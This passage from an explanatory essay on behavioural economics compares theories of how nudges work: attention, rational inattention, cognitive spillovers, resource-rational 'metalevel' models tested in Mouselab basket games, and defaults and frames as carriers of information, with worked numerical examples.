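where θ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on whatever the diner is not looking at. Take the inattentive diner's scores of 5.8 for the salad and 6.0 for the pasta, and let θ be 0.3. The rate is 4.0 towards the salad during looks at the salad and 4.26 towards the pasta during looks at the pasta. The salad pulls ahead once it gets 52% of the looking time.

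Moving a tenth of the looking time from the pasta to the salad adds 0.1 × 0.7 × (5.8 + 6.0), or about 0.83, to the average rate. Because this amount grows with the sum of the two values, eye-level placement should have more effect when the diner likes both dishes than when the diner is lukewarm about both. A flat bonus would be the same size in either case.

The model treats the discount as a fact about perception. Callaway (2019), in *Attention Allocation in Decision Making as Optimal Sequential Sampling*, asks why attention would bias perceived value, and suggests that some of the apparent bias comes from people sensibly choosing what to look at. In Callaway's model, each look gives a noisy sample of an item's value, and people look wherever another sample is most likely to improve the decision. Callaway compared the model with eye-tracking data from people choosing among three snacks they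 had already rated. Choices between two options remained a challenge for the model.

The two accounts differ on whether drawing attention to a mediocre dish helps it. In the attentional diffusion model, looking longer at any dish with a positive value helps it. If looking is sampling, a person who has barely glanced at a dish will assume it is about average, as in Gabaix's formula, so a longer look at a below-average dish will lower their estimate of it. Putting bruised fruit at eye level would increase its sales under the first account and reduce them under the second.

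### Paying for information

Rational inattention is more general than sparsity or sampling because it lets people learn anything about the options, in any way, though learning lowers their utility. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, measure the amount learned by the drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and subtract λ from utility for each unit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so learning for certain which is true lowers utility by about 0.69λ.

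Suppose the diner knows that one dish is better by 0.6 points but has no idea which. Knowing for certain would improve the choice by 0.3 points on average, since a blind guess is right half the time. At λ = 1, certainty costs more than that, so the diner learns a little and then chooses. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy leads to choices with the probabilities

P(option i) = e^((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) / (the sum of the same expression over all options)

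where vᵢ is the option's true value and αᵢ measures how promising it looked beforehand. If all the options looked alike beforehand, the α terms cancel and the formula is the logistic rule with every score divided by λ. The diner picks the better dish 65% of the time at λ = 1 and 77% at λ = 0.5. Unlike in random utility theory, the randomness comes from mistakes that the diner could have avoided by paying more attention.

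Matějka and McKay's model also differs from the ordinary logistic rule in how it treats duplicates. Suppose the menu lists the same pasta twice under two names, and the diner knows it. If each pasta scores 6.6 and the salad scores 7.2, the salad's share falls from 65% to 48% under the ordinary logistic rule. In their model, the diner ignores the duplicate, so the salad's share stays at 65%.

In this model, a nudge can only lower λ, making it easier to find out which dish is better, or change the α terms, changing what the diner expects before looking. As information gets harder to get, choices depend less on the true values and more on those expectations. The model has no attention factor for health that a label could raise.

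### Whether one feature gains at another's expense

In Gabaix's basic model each feature has its own attention parameter, m, so a health label can raise the weight on health and leave the weight on taste at 0.6. Focusing theory works the same way, because a feature's weight depends only on its own range. In the version of salience theory that Gabaix sets out, the multipliers add up to 1, so raising the multiplier on health lowers the one on taste by the same amount.

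The choice between the pasta and the salad is a poor test of this, because the salad's share is 65% if taste keeps its weight and 62% if both weights move to 0.5. A better test is a choice between two equally healthy dishes that differ by 3 points on taste. The diner picks the tastier one 86% of the time at a taste weight of 0.6 and 82% at 0.5. If attention to health doesn't reduce the weight on taste, the label should have no effect on this choice.

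In the food experiments, the weight on taste fell by more than half with a health cue. This suggests that health and taste compete for attention, though some people may simply have taken the cue as a request to ignore taste. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz define attention as a scarce mental resource whose use for one purpose excludes others, but they add that it consists of several capacities rather than a single pool.

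If attention is limited, a nudge that makes people think harder about lunch may leave them with less attention for other decisions. The best evidence comes from a series of experiments by Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, beginning with *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers* (2019). Participants earned €0.40 for remembering a number for 30 seconds. During that time, they could also earn €0.10 by working out which of three long sums was largest. One answer, picked at random, was preselected as the default. Participants had to hold down a key to see the sums, which let the researchers measure how long they attended to them.

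When the number was easy to remember, people stuck with the default 32% of the time, about as often as the default was right. When the number was hard, they stuck with it 60% of the time, and in about a third of cases they never looked at the sums. The researchers then tried two nudges. One kept the sums on the screen, and the other removed the default so that people had to choose. Keeping the sums on the screen cut reliance on the default from 60% to 41% when the number was hard, but made almost no difference when it was easy, since people were already paying attention.

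The published version, *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2022), reports that such nudges improve the targeted decision and worsen others. Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht (2023) reproduced its results from the original data in *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)*. Among 608 laboratory participants, the nudges raised accuracy on the sums from 60% to 71%. Recall of the numbers fell by 3 to 4 points from 76%, depending on the statistical controls. In an online version with a different memory task, performance on that task fell by 11 points. At the 2019 rates of pay, an 11-point gain on the sums and a 3-point loss on the numbers are each worth about a cent per round. Total earnings in the laboratory did not change. The losses were larger for people with lower cognitive capacity and for complex decisions.

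A later experiment tested nudges that should have the opposite effect. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024), in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, gave 840 people 60 seconds per round to divide between two tasks. One was finding the largest of five sums, worth €0.30, and the other was matching pairs of hidden numbers in a memory game, worth up to €0.30. In the baseline condition, the sums task had a default answer that was right 20% of the time. In a second condition the default was right 80% of the time, and in a third the sums were shorter but the default was still right only 20% of the time. Participants knew how accurate the default was.

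| | Baseline | Better default | Shorter sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on the sums | 17.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Rounds in which people ignored the sums | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| Earnings per round from the sums (cents) | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Earnings per round from the memory game (cents) | 18.9 | 23.1 | 23.0 |

The changes targeted only the sums, but performance on the memory game improved by about as much, because people gave it the time they had saved. Someone who measured only the sums would have missed about half of the benefit and misjudged who benefited. Among the quarter of participants who did worst on the sums, over 85% of the gain came from the sums. Among the quarter who did best, only 3% came from the sums and the rest came from the memory game.

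The better default also generally drew attention away from the sums. Shortening the sums instead had mixed effects, encouraging people who had been ignoring them to try, while people who had been working hard on them finished sooner.

In this experiment, participants could use the time they saved for only one other activity, which was paid. Outside a laboratory, people might spend it on anything, so the benefit would be harder to detect. Still, the two sets of results suggest that a trial of a health label should measure more than salads sold. A label that requires diners to compare options and one that removes the need to compare could sell the same amount of salad but have opposite effects on what diners do next.

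### Whether high stakes make nudges weaker

If people spend attention where it matters, they should need less help with important choices. In the sparsity formula, suppose health becomes twice as important to the diner, perhaps after a diagnosis, raising its true weight to 1.2. The cost term falls to a quarter of its old size, attention rises from 2/3 to 11/12, and the effective weight becomes 1.1. A label that raised attention to 1 would then add 0.4 points to the salad's lead, instead of 0.8. Rational inattention also predicts fewer mistakes at higher stakes, since doubling every value in the formula has the same effect as halving λ when the options looked alike beforehand.

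Salience theory does not predict this, because doubling every number on the menu would double both the numerator and the denominator of the salience formula and leave attention unchanged.

Gabaix's ten measurements fit the first prediction, but they compare different goods. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023). They offered 2,306 online workers a bonus for completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. Reminder emails raised completion by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4, and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. People with more at stake were better at remembering on their own, but reminders helped more the longer people had to wait.

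The experiment was meant mainly to test whether people know how much such help is worth. This matters for the models above, because sparsity and rational inattention both assume that people know roughly how much effort attention takes. If people valued reminders correctly, there would also be little policy reason to provide them free, since anyone who wanted one could set it.

Some people find reminder emails annoying, so the price they would pay for a reminder does not settle the question by itself. Bronchetti and colleagues looked at how that price changed with the bonus for completing the survey. If reminders raise the chance of completing it by 29 points, each extra dollar of bonus makes them worth about 29 cents more. The annoyance is the same whatever the bonus, so it does not affect this change. For each extra dollar, people would pay only 7 cents more instead of 29 at the low bonuses,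 and 2 cents more instead of 16 at the high ones. Across all the conditions, they underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%.

A field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni on an online coding course tested a planner that put lessons into their calendars. People used the planner more when the researchers paid them more to complete lessons, but the estimated increase was smaller than it would be if they valued the planner correctly. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they did.

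A third experiment tested whether practice helps. Bronchetti and colleagues asked 1,465 people to judge whether an image of 100 equations contained more correct or more incorrect ones, and offered to sell them an easier version. One easier version had only 10 equations, which raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, and the other had a much more lopsided mix, which raised it by 26. So each extra dollar of reward should have raised the price people would pay by 19 or 26 cents. In the first round, it rose by 10 cents for the shorter task and did not rise for the lopsided one. In the second round, after people had tried the hard and easy versions, it rose by 3 cents for each. For the shorter task, the decline came mostly from people whose feedback showed that they had done at least as well on the long version, and who seem to have read too much into a few lucky results.

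## The view that nudges make some thinking cheaper

A colour code on the menu might work by saving effort. It would let diners compare the dishes on health at a glance, so those who care about health would make the comparison more often. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths first sketched a general model of this idea in 2020. Their 2023 paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, develops the model and tests it on defaults, suggestions and highlighted information.

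The model belongs to resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that assumes people make the best use of limited mental resources. A resource-rational person maximises the value of the option they choose minus the effort of the thinking that led to it. It therefore makes sense to ignore health if checking it takes more effort than the better lunch is worth. Rational inattention has a similar trade-off, but it assumes the same rate of effort for every kind of learning. In this model, each piece of thinking takes its own amount of effort, so a label can make one piece easier and leave the others unchanged.

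### Deciding what to think about

Before choosing a dish, the diner has to decide which facts to consider, in what order, and when to stop. This is the metalevel problem. Callaway and colleagues write it as a Markov decision process, the standard description in artificial intelligence of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new state. The chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. In the metalevel version, all of this happens inside the person's head:

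- The states are beliefs. The diner may be sure that the pasta's taste is 8 but have only a vague idea of its healthiness.
- The actions are thinking operations, such as reading a label or recalling what is in the sauce.
- A transition rule describes how each operation changes the beliefs.
- Every operation has a cost, except for a special one that stops the thinking. The person then takes the option that looks best and receives what it is really worth.

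The person's total reward is therefore

U(chosen option) − (cost of operation 1 + cost of operation 2 + …)

where U is the option's true value. Thinking can only pay off by changing which option the person picks.

A nudge changes this problem by making an operation take less effort, adding a new operation, or giving the person a fact at the start that changes their initial beliefs. This changes the best way to think, and the choice changes as a result. Researchers predict a nudge's effect by solving the metalevel problem with and without it and comparing the results.

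### What one look is worth

Suppose two options seem equally good, and the person can look up one more fact about one of them. The fact will move that option's value up or down by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the news is good, the person takes the option and gains. If it is bad, they take the other one and lose nothing. Good news comes half the time and is worth 4 points on average, so the look is worth about 2 points. For any standard deviation σ,

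value of a look = 0.4 × σ

Looking at the fact is worthwhile if the penalty for looking is 1 point but not if it is 3. A nudge that cuts the penalty from 3 points to 1 therefore makes the person consider a fact they would otherwise have ignored.

The look is worth less if one option is already ahead. With a lead of d points, its value is

σ × [φ(d/σ) − (d/σ) × (1 − Φ(d/σ))]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. With a lead of 5 points and the same standard deviation of 5, the look is worth only 0.4 points, so even a cost of 1 is too much. At that cost, looking stops being worthwhile once the lead passes about 2.5 points. The nudge will have no effect on people who already have a clear favourite.

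A nudge that makes thinking easier can change a choice without changing the decision weights. Suppose the diner whose true weights on taste and health are both 0.6 knows how the dishes taste but assumes that each has a healthiness of 5 until they check. The pasta then leads the salad by 1.8 points. If healthiness varies between dishes with a standard deviation of 2, checking both dishes improves the diner's choice by 0.13 points on average. A diner who finds checking as unpleasant as losing 0.3 points will skip it and order the pasta. If a colour code makes checking only as unpleasant as losing 0.1 points, the diner checks, finds the salad ahead by 0.6, and orders it.

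If the two dishes are instead equally tasty, checking is worth 0.68 points, so the diner would have checked without the colour code, and the code changes nothing. A heavier weight on health would make the healthier dish more popular in both cases. The two explanations therefore predict that a label will change different choices.

Thinking usually takes several steps, and the best sequence is hard to compute. In 2020 Callaway and colleagues used a shortcut called the meta-greedy rule, which comes from Russell and Wefald's work on how computers should allocate their reasoning. At each step, the person picks the operation that would gain the most if they had to choose right after it, and stops when no operation is worth its cost. The rule can stop too early. Suppose an option trails by 10 points and two facts about it are unknown, each with a standard deviation of 5. Looking up one is worth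 0.04 points, but looking up both is worth 0.25. If each lookup costs 0.1 points, the rule looks up neither, although looking up both would gain 0.05 points overall. In an earlier study by Gul and colleagues, the rule explained people's behaviour nearly as well as the best sequence did.

### Baskets with hidden contents

To see what people think about, Callaway and colleagues tested the model with Mouselab, a method psychologists developed in the 1980s. Information is hidden in cells on a screen, and participants pay to uncover each cell. Each click represents a thinking operation, its price represents mental effort, and the uncovered cells represent what the person believes.

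*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes the 2023 games in detail because it tests AI language models on them. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) gives newer estimates of how the original human participants behaved.

In each game, the player chooses one of several baskets, which contain different numbers of several types of prize. The screen shows how many points each type is worth, and these values always add up to 30. The number of each type in each basket is hidden at first. It averages 5, usually lies between 3 and 7, and never exceeds 10. A basket pays the total value of its prizes, so a basket picked at random pays 150 points on average. Thirty points are worth one cent.

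The instructions include an example in which A prizes are worth 23 points and B prizes 7. The player uncovers three cells, losing 2 points for each, learns that basket 4 has five A prizes, and picks it without checking its B prizes. The basket has four B prizes, so the player earns 115 + 28 = 143 points, or 137 after subtracting the 6 points lost by uncovering cells.

The payoff is the same weighted sum that describes the diner's choice, except that the experimenters set the weights and print them on the screen. This lets them distinguish a low weight from a lack of attention. If players choose as though B prizes were worth less than 7 points, the most likely reason is that they often left the B cells covered. A player who never uncovers them will choose as though B prizes were worth nothing, even while knowing their true value. Nudges in this game can therefore change the effective weights,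 meaning the weights implied by players' choices, but not what the prizes are worth.

The table summarises the three experiments. Earnings are in points, after the cost of looking.

| Nudge | Grid | Scored games per player | Cost of a look | Average earnings without and with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 or 5 prizes, 2 or 5 baskets | 32, half with a default | 2 | 161; 175 |
| Suggestion | 2 or 5 prizes, 5 baskets (6 with a suggestion) | 30, of which 10 had an early suggestion and 10 a late one | 2 | 171; 171 (early), 174 (late) |
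| Highlighting | 3 prizes, 5 baskets | 28, half with a highlighted prize | 3, or 1 for the highlighted prize | 168; 175 |

### Defaults

In half of the default games, the player could accept a recommended basket before uncovering anything. Players who declined it carried on as usual. The recommended basket was the one with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value. The instructions explained this and that the basket would pay the most if all the prizes were worth the same.

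Whether to accept the default depends on how good it is and how much better the player could do by looking. The default is the basket with the most prizes, which has more of every type on average, so its expected payoff is the same however the 30 points are divided among the types. If the number of prizes in a cell has a standard deviation of 2, which fits the range in the instructions, the default is worth about 181 points on average in a game with five prize types and five baskets.

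The benefit of looking depends on the prize values. If there are two prizes worth 15 points each, the default is certainly the best basket, so looking wastes points. If they are worth 29 and 1 and there are five baskets, the default yields about 199 points on average. A player who uncovers all five cells for the valuable prize and picks the basket with the highest number averages about 207, even after 10 points are deducted for looking. Callaway and colleagues call weights of 29 and 1 more idiosyncratic than weights of 15 and 15. They measure this by adding up how far each prize's value is from an equal split, which gives 28 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The model implies that people with unusual weights should decline defaults more often, just as an employee with unusual finances has more reason to look beyond the standard pension plan.

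A default should also change behaviour more in larger problems. With equally valuable prizes, finding the best basket in a grid of two prizes and two baskets takes 8 points and gains about 24 over a random pick. In a grid of five prizes and five baskets, it takes 50 points and gains only 31. No sensible player would uncover the whole larger grid, so the default gives them information that would not have been worth uncovering themselves.

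In 51% of the games without a default, players chose the basket that would have been the default. With the default, they chose it 88% of the time, and their average earnings rose by 14 points. *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* reports that the experiments confirmed the model's predictions for defaults, suggestions and highlighting.

Cherep and colleagues found that players were more likely to end up with the default basket in smaller grids. This doesn't necessarily contradict the model, which predicts how much a default raises a basket's chance of being chosen above the rate expected from random choice. That rate is half with two baskets and a fifth with five. For unusual weights, Cherep and colleagues plot earnings rather than how often players accepted the default. Earnings are a poor measure of acceptance, because a player who accepts the default can expect the same payoff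 whatever the weights.

Players accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. This is not a sign of carelessness, because they had to decide before uncovering any cells and had almost no way to tell the two cases apart. They may have been slightly too reluctant to accept, since the AI models that accepted every default earned about 179.5 points, compared with 175 for people.

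Unlike most real defaults, this one came with an accurate explanation and took one click to turn down. Employees whose company enrols them in a 401(k) usually get no such explanation, and have to do some paperwork to leave. The experiment tests whether people use a default to save the work of comparing options, but it cannot show whether employees stay enrolled because they forget or put off the paperwork.

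### Suggestions

In the suggestion games, a message suggested one basket and revealed one of its cells for free. Early suggestions appeared at the start and were for a basket chosen at random from six. Late suggestions appeared after the player had chosen one of five baskets, and were for a sixth basket that had just been added. The free cell was always the one with the highest number in that basket, but players were told only that the message would reveal how many prizes of one type the basket had.

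In one early suggestion that Cherep and colleagues reproduce, A prizes are worth 19 points and B prizes 11, and the message reveals that basket 6 has eight A prizes. Before the message, every basket has an expected value of 150 points, and uncovering an A cell is worth about 15 points, far more than the 2 points the player gives up to do it. After the message, basket 6 has an expected value of 207, with 152 from its A prizes and 55 expected from its B prizes. Uncovering an A cell in another basket is now worth only 1.1 points, so a player following the meta-greedy rule stops and accepts the suggestion. If the message had revealed eight B prizes instead, the basket's expected value would be 183. Uncovering another A cell would be worth 4 points, so the player should keep looking.

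The model implies that people should accept late suggestions less often than early ones, because when a late suggestion arrives, the player already has reason to like another basket. Suppose the player has chosen a basket with seven A prizes, which has an expected value of 188. The suggested basket with eight B prizes would have looked best at the start, but now it has a lower expected value than the chosen one.

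Players accepted 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones, compared with the 17% expected from picking at random among six baskets. The difference between early and late is in the predicted direction, but its size is uncertain. In their 2025 analysis of the same players, Cherep and colleagues used a different statistical model and estimated 37% and 34%. Suggestions made little difference to earnings, which is unsurprising because the suggested baskets were no better than the rest.

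The free cell also misled players slightly, because it was always the highest in its basket. Anyone who took it for a typical cell would overestimate the basket, by about 17 points on average with two prizes and 14 with five. The suggestion saved players a look but gave them selected information, so even someone who thinks carefully will lean towards the suggested basket if they do not know how the designer picked the fact.

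### Highlighting

Highlighting is the simplest case for this view because it changes only the number of points needed to uncover a cell. In half of the games, cells for one randomly chosen type of prize took 1 point each to uncover instead of 3.

Suppose the prizes are worth 16, 13 and 1. With the same standard deviation of 2, the first look at a cell is worth 0.8 times the prize's value, which gives 12.8, 10.4 and 0.8 points. Without highlighting, the player should start with the 16-point prize and never look at the 1-point prize. The effect of a highlight depends on where it falls:

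- On the 16-point prize, it leaves the first look unchanged but makes it worth uncovering more cells of that type.
- On the 13-point prize, it raises the net value of a first look from 7.4 to 9.4. This is still just below the 9.8 for the 16-point prize, so the player starts in the same place. But they are more likely to look at the 13-point prize afterwards, and its effective weight rises.
- On the 1-point prize, it has no effect, because a look worth 0.8 points is not worth a cost of 1.

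In general, a player who follows the meta-greedy rule will start with the highlighted prize only if its value is the highest or within 2.5 points of the highest.

Players looked first at the highlighted prize 94% of the time when it was the most valuable and 57% of the time when it was not, and they uncovered fewer highlighted cells in the second case. So they did take the prize values into account, but 57% is more than we would expect under the meta-greedy rule unless the prizes were often close in value. Players who intended to look at two types of prize anyway may have begun with the cheaper one because the order mattered little. Or the highlight may have drawn their eye regardless of the prize's value, which is the bottom-up attention that Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe. The first look alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

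Highlighting raised average earnings by 7 points, but this does not show that people chose better baskets. Each look at the highlighted prize saved 2 points, so four looks would save 8, enough to account for the whole increase.

### Thinking that nobody can see

The clearest objection is that these experiments can observe thinking only because the game turns it into clicks. Nobody sees which facts a diner considers at the counter, or how much effort each one takes to consider. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory researchers would have to infer the thinking process from behaviour, but reply that even a heavily simplified model may be good enough to design helpful nudges.

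This is a reasonable reply for someone designing a nudge, since they can test whether it works. It is less helpful for explaining existing nudges. If researchers can freely choose how much effort the model assigns to considering each feature, they can explain any neglected feature by saying that it was hard to think about. They need a separate measure of that effort, such as how long it takes to read a label. Even in the basket game, the price of a click may not capture all the effort, because players also have to multiply and add in their heads, which the model treats as effortless.

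The same difficulty affects a natural test of the theory. If nudges work by saving effort, their effect should change when people have less mental capacity to spare. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2022) reviews studies that put people under time pressure, gave them something else to think about, or looked at differences in self-control. In most of them, nudges worked about equally well in all conditions. But Altmann and colleagues found that people stuck with a default nearly twice as often when they had to remember a difficult number.

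The metalevel model can fit both results. Suppose a nudge cuts the cost of the look worth 2 points from 1.5 to 0.5. People will look with or without the nudge, so it has no effect. If mental load doubles both costs, to 3 and 1, people will look only with the nudge. If load then triples those costs, to 9 and 3, nobody will look even with the nudge. Load could therefore strengthen some nudges and weaken others, and its average effect could be close to zero. But unless researchers know the costs, the model can fit almost any result.

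### Whether people think as well as the model assumes

The model also assumes that people choose what to think about almost as well as possible. Callaway and colleagues reply that this assumption is not essential, and that researchers could use a different rule for choosing thoughts in the same framework.

The results of the games are mixed on this point. Without nudges, players averaged between 161 and 171 points. Cherep and colleagues report that choosing at random yields 150 points and that the best possible result is about 184, so players got between a third and three fifths of the possible gain over random choice. This comparison is rough because it applies one maximum to games with different grids and costs.

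Other evidence is less favourable. The model requires people to have a fair idea of what a piece of thinking is worth before they do it. In the experiments by Bronchetti and colleagues, people greatly underestimated the value of reminders, and practice did not make them better at judging the value of an easier task. Someone who misjudges what thinking is worth could ignore a useful label or put effort into a useless one.

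The assumption lets researchers predict the effect of a nudge that nobody has tried, because they can work out the best way to think under the new arrangement. If they instead fitted a rule to people's behaviour under one label, they would have to hope that it still held under another. The meta-greedy rule is a compromise, since it is simpler than the best sequence but still responds to changes in how much effort thinking takes.

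In *Nudges for people who think*, the published version of *Nudges for Thinkers*, Szollosi, Wang‑Ly and Newell (2025) question whether mental effort is a cost at all. They point out that people do crosswords and play chess for fun, and that the same person may seek out mental effort in one setting and avoid it in another. In a metalevel model, this would mean that some operations have a negative cost, at least for some people. The equations allow this, but researchers would have even more to measure.

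Their wider complaint, that the idea of the "cognitive miser" is too vague to predict when a nudge will work, applies less well here. A resource-rational chooser keeps thinking as long as the expected benefit outweighs the effort. The model also predicts who will respond to a nudge. For example, it implies that a colour code will not affect diners who don't care about health, because learning how healthy a dish is could never change their choice. Szollosi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about people who don't share the nudger's goals, but from a different argument.

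### What the chooser makes of the nudger

Callaway and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out what a nudge communicates, and they offer no solution. People may choose differently if they work out what the nudger wants. The default experiment partly avoids this problem because its instructions told players exactly how the recommended basket was chosen.

The suggestion experiment has the same problem. Suppose the message reveals that a basket has five A prizes, again with A prizes worth 19 points and B prizes worth 11. A trusting player takes five as an average number and still expects the basket to pay 150 points. A player who realises that the designer always reveals the highest number in the basket infers that it has at most five B prizes, and about three and a half on average. This player expects the basket to pay about 133 points. Both players have seen the same cell at the same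 cost, but the suggestion makes the basket less attractive to the second player.

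## The view that nudges carry information

A player who works out how the designer picked the free cell treats the suggestion as a message from someone with a purpose. People may treat ordinary nudges the same way. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, point out that another person usually chooses the default or the wording, and that this choice tends to give people useful information. On this view, a diner who notices this can reasonably order differently when the menu's presentation changes, even though the dishes and the diner's values are the same, because the nudge has changed what the diner believes.

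### Defaults as recommendations

In 2006, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein published experiments on both people who set defaults and people who learn which default was set. In one, people imagined setting a policy on organ donation. Those who were willing to donate their own organs, and who thought others should, were more likely to make donation the default. In two others, people learned which default a policymaker had set for organ donation or a retirement plan. If the default was to donate or enrol, they tended to infer that the policymaker would personally do so and thought others should too.

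*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports that all three results held up in a repeat with 602 Americans. The repeat added a version of the policy with no default, and people still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. They saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. A company therefore probably reveals more about its opinion by starting to enrol staff automatically than by leaving them to sign up.

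A default may convey more when people do not expect it. Kleiman-Lynch and McKenzie (2022) tested this idea with a choice between a sedan and an SUV. Making the SUV the default changed people's choices compared with having no default, but making the sedan the default had no significant effect. If people already assumed the sedan was the normal default, they would have learned nothing new from seeing it.

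However, recommendations cannot fully explain the effect of automatic enrolment. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, employees hired just before the default changed did not adopt the new one.

Defaults also affect what we can infer about people's preferences from their choices. Suppose half of all diners prefer salad to pasta. When salad is the default, 95% of those who prefer salad end up with it, and so do 50% of those who prefer pasta. Someone eating salad then has a 66% chance of preferring it (0.95 / 1.45). When pasta is the default, 60% of those who prefer salad ask for it, as do 5% of those who prefer pasta, so someone eating salad has a 92% chance of preferring it (0.60 / 0.65). Eating salad is weaker evidence of a preference for it when salad is the default, since the default may explain the choice instead.

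Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, tested whether people consider defaults when they infer someone's preference from a choice. They showed 120 American adults illustrated stories in which children chose broccoli or chocolate as a snack after their parents had marked the recommended bowl, the default, with a star. Participants rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). Children who chose broccoli were rated 2.05 on average when it was starred and 1.43 when the chocolate was starred. Children who chose chocolate were rated 3.87 when it was starred and 3.84 when it was not, and this difference was not statistically significant.

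Liu and colleagues explain that a child who takes the recommended broccoli may just be obeying, whereas a child who takes the recommended chocolate probably wanted it anyway. The result fits that account, but both chocolate scores were close to the maximum of 4, which left little room for a difference between them.

People also seem to know that others judge them in this way. Leong (2020), *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, reports five experiments in which people could choose which default they would face. When others were watching, people who wanted to send a good signal preferred a default they would have to reject, while people whose choice would send a bad signal preferred one they could simply accept.

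### How the message enters the score

Suppose the diner who weights taste at 0.6 and health at 0.4 can't tell from the menu how healthy the salad is. The diner thinks its healthiness is equally likely to be 9 or, if the kitchen uses a lot of dressing, 5. The average is 7, so the salad scores 5.8 against the pasta's 6.0, and the diner picks the salad 45% of the time.

Now the kitchen makes the salad the default. The diner thinks that a kitchen with a healthy salad would do this 80% of the time and a kitchen with an unhealthy one 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

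P(healthy | salad is the default) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The salad's expected healthiness rises to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, so its score rises to 3.0 + 3.28 = 6.28, and the diner now chooses it 57% of the time. The weights are still 0.6 and 0.4.

If the kitchen had made the pasta the default, the same reasoning would lower the salad's expected healthiness to 5.8, and the diner would choose the salad 34% of the time. A diner who thought the kitchen set its defaults at random would learn nothing from either one and would still choose the salad 45% of the time. The effect of a default should therefore depend on who set it and why, which the diner's weights and attention do not determine.

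The information view also predicts that people will respond more when they care more about what the nudge tells them. The diner who weights taste at 0.9 and health at 0.1 gains only 0.12 points from the same news, so the salad's chance rises from 9% to 10%. A flat bonus of 0.48 points, the first diner's gain, would have raised it to 14%. Researchers could therefore tell a changed belief from a flat bonus by comparing diners whose weights they already knew, though not by adding dishes to the menu. A changed belief should also outlast the nudge, because a diner who now thinks the salad is healthy has a reason to order it next week, after the default has gone.

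### Frames

A frame is one of several equivalent ways to describe the same fact. A shop can label ground beef "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people respond better to the first label. Leong argues that this response, usually considered irrational, can be reasonable because speakers do not pick frames at random, so the two logically equivalent labels carry different information. For example, people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it was.

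In the model, this kind of frame changes the standard people use to judge a feature. A basketball player who makes 40% of their shots looks good if the average player makes 35% and poor if the average is 45%. People who read about a player's "shots made" guessed a lower average for players in general than people who read about "shots missed", so the player looked better to them.

Leong tested whether this inference is enough to produce the framing effect. One group saw a frame and stated what they inferred about the average. Each person in a second group saw no frame, but received one of the first group's guesses as background information and rated the same fully described player. The second group's ratings still showed the framing effect. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess the average, showed a weaker framing effect for basketball but not for a medical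 question. These results show that beliefs can produce a framing effect without mood or attention, though mood or attention may also contribute when people see the frame itself.

### Whether people set defaults on purpose

A default carries information only if the people who set defaults have some understanding of how they work. Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues reported in *Default neglect in attempts at social influence* (2017) that people often lack this understanding. In 11 studies, more than 2,800 people, including managers and students of law, business and medicine, tried to steer someone else towards a particular option by choosing which option to present as the default. They picked the more effective default about as often as chance would predict. Margaret Neale, one of the researchers, adds in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Power of Doing Nothing* that policymakers do not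 use defaults consistently either.

Jung, Sun and Nelson then tried three new settings, and 65% of people picked the right default. Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Jung et al*, maintained that the neglect persists. They objected that the new settings measured people's beliefs about defaults rather than how people set them.

Further experiments with students in San Diego suggest that the original task was confusing. In the simplest one, 146 students imagined meeting a friend for lunch at one of two restaurants. They chose between two text messages, each naming one restaurant and offering to switch to the other, and 88% sent the one that named the restaurant they had been told to prefer. In another, 167 students decided the order in which a university would automatically enrol people in two courses, and 78% chose the default that served their goal. Most of the rest gave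 reasons for wanting the other order, so they probably ignored the goal and followed their own opinion.

The researchers also repeated one of the original studies, in which participants play a chief executive who wants a new employee to take a particular job. One job pays $30 more a week, and the other offers ten more days of holiday a year. In the original wording, whoever made one job the default also had to describe the pros and cons of switching to the other. Someone who wanted to emphasize the advantages of the better-paid job therefore had to make the other job the default. With this wording, 39% of participants chose the right default, compared with 62% when the task only asked which job to assign automatically. In a larger experiment with 779 students, 44% chose correctly when the text described the job the employee could switch to, and 57% when it described the job the employee already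 had.

People can set defaults strategically, but not reliably when the task is complicated. This affects how much a chooser should infer from a default. If kitchens matched their defaults to the healthiness of their salads 88% of the time, the diner's chance of ordering the default salad would rise from 45% to 60%. If they matched only 62% of the time, it would rise to 50%.

How much information a default carries depends on the motives of the person who set it, as well as their competence. In a repeated game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, people who set defaults picked the helpful one 98% of the time when their interests matched the chooser's and 56% of the time when their interests conflicted. In the second case, the default gave the chooser almost no information.

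### Bayesian persuasion

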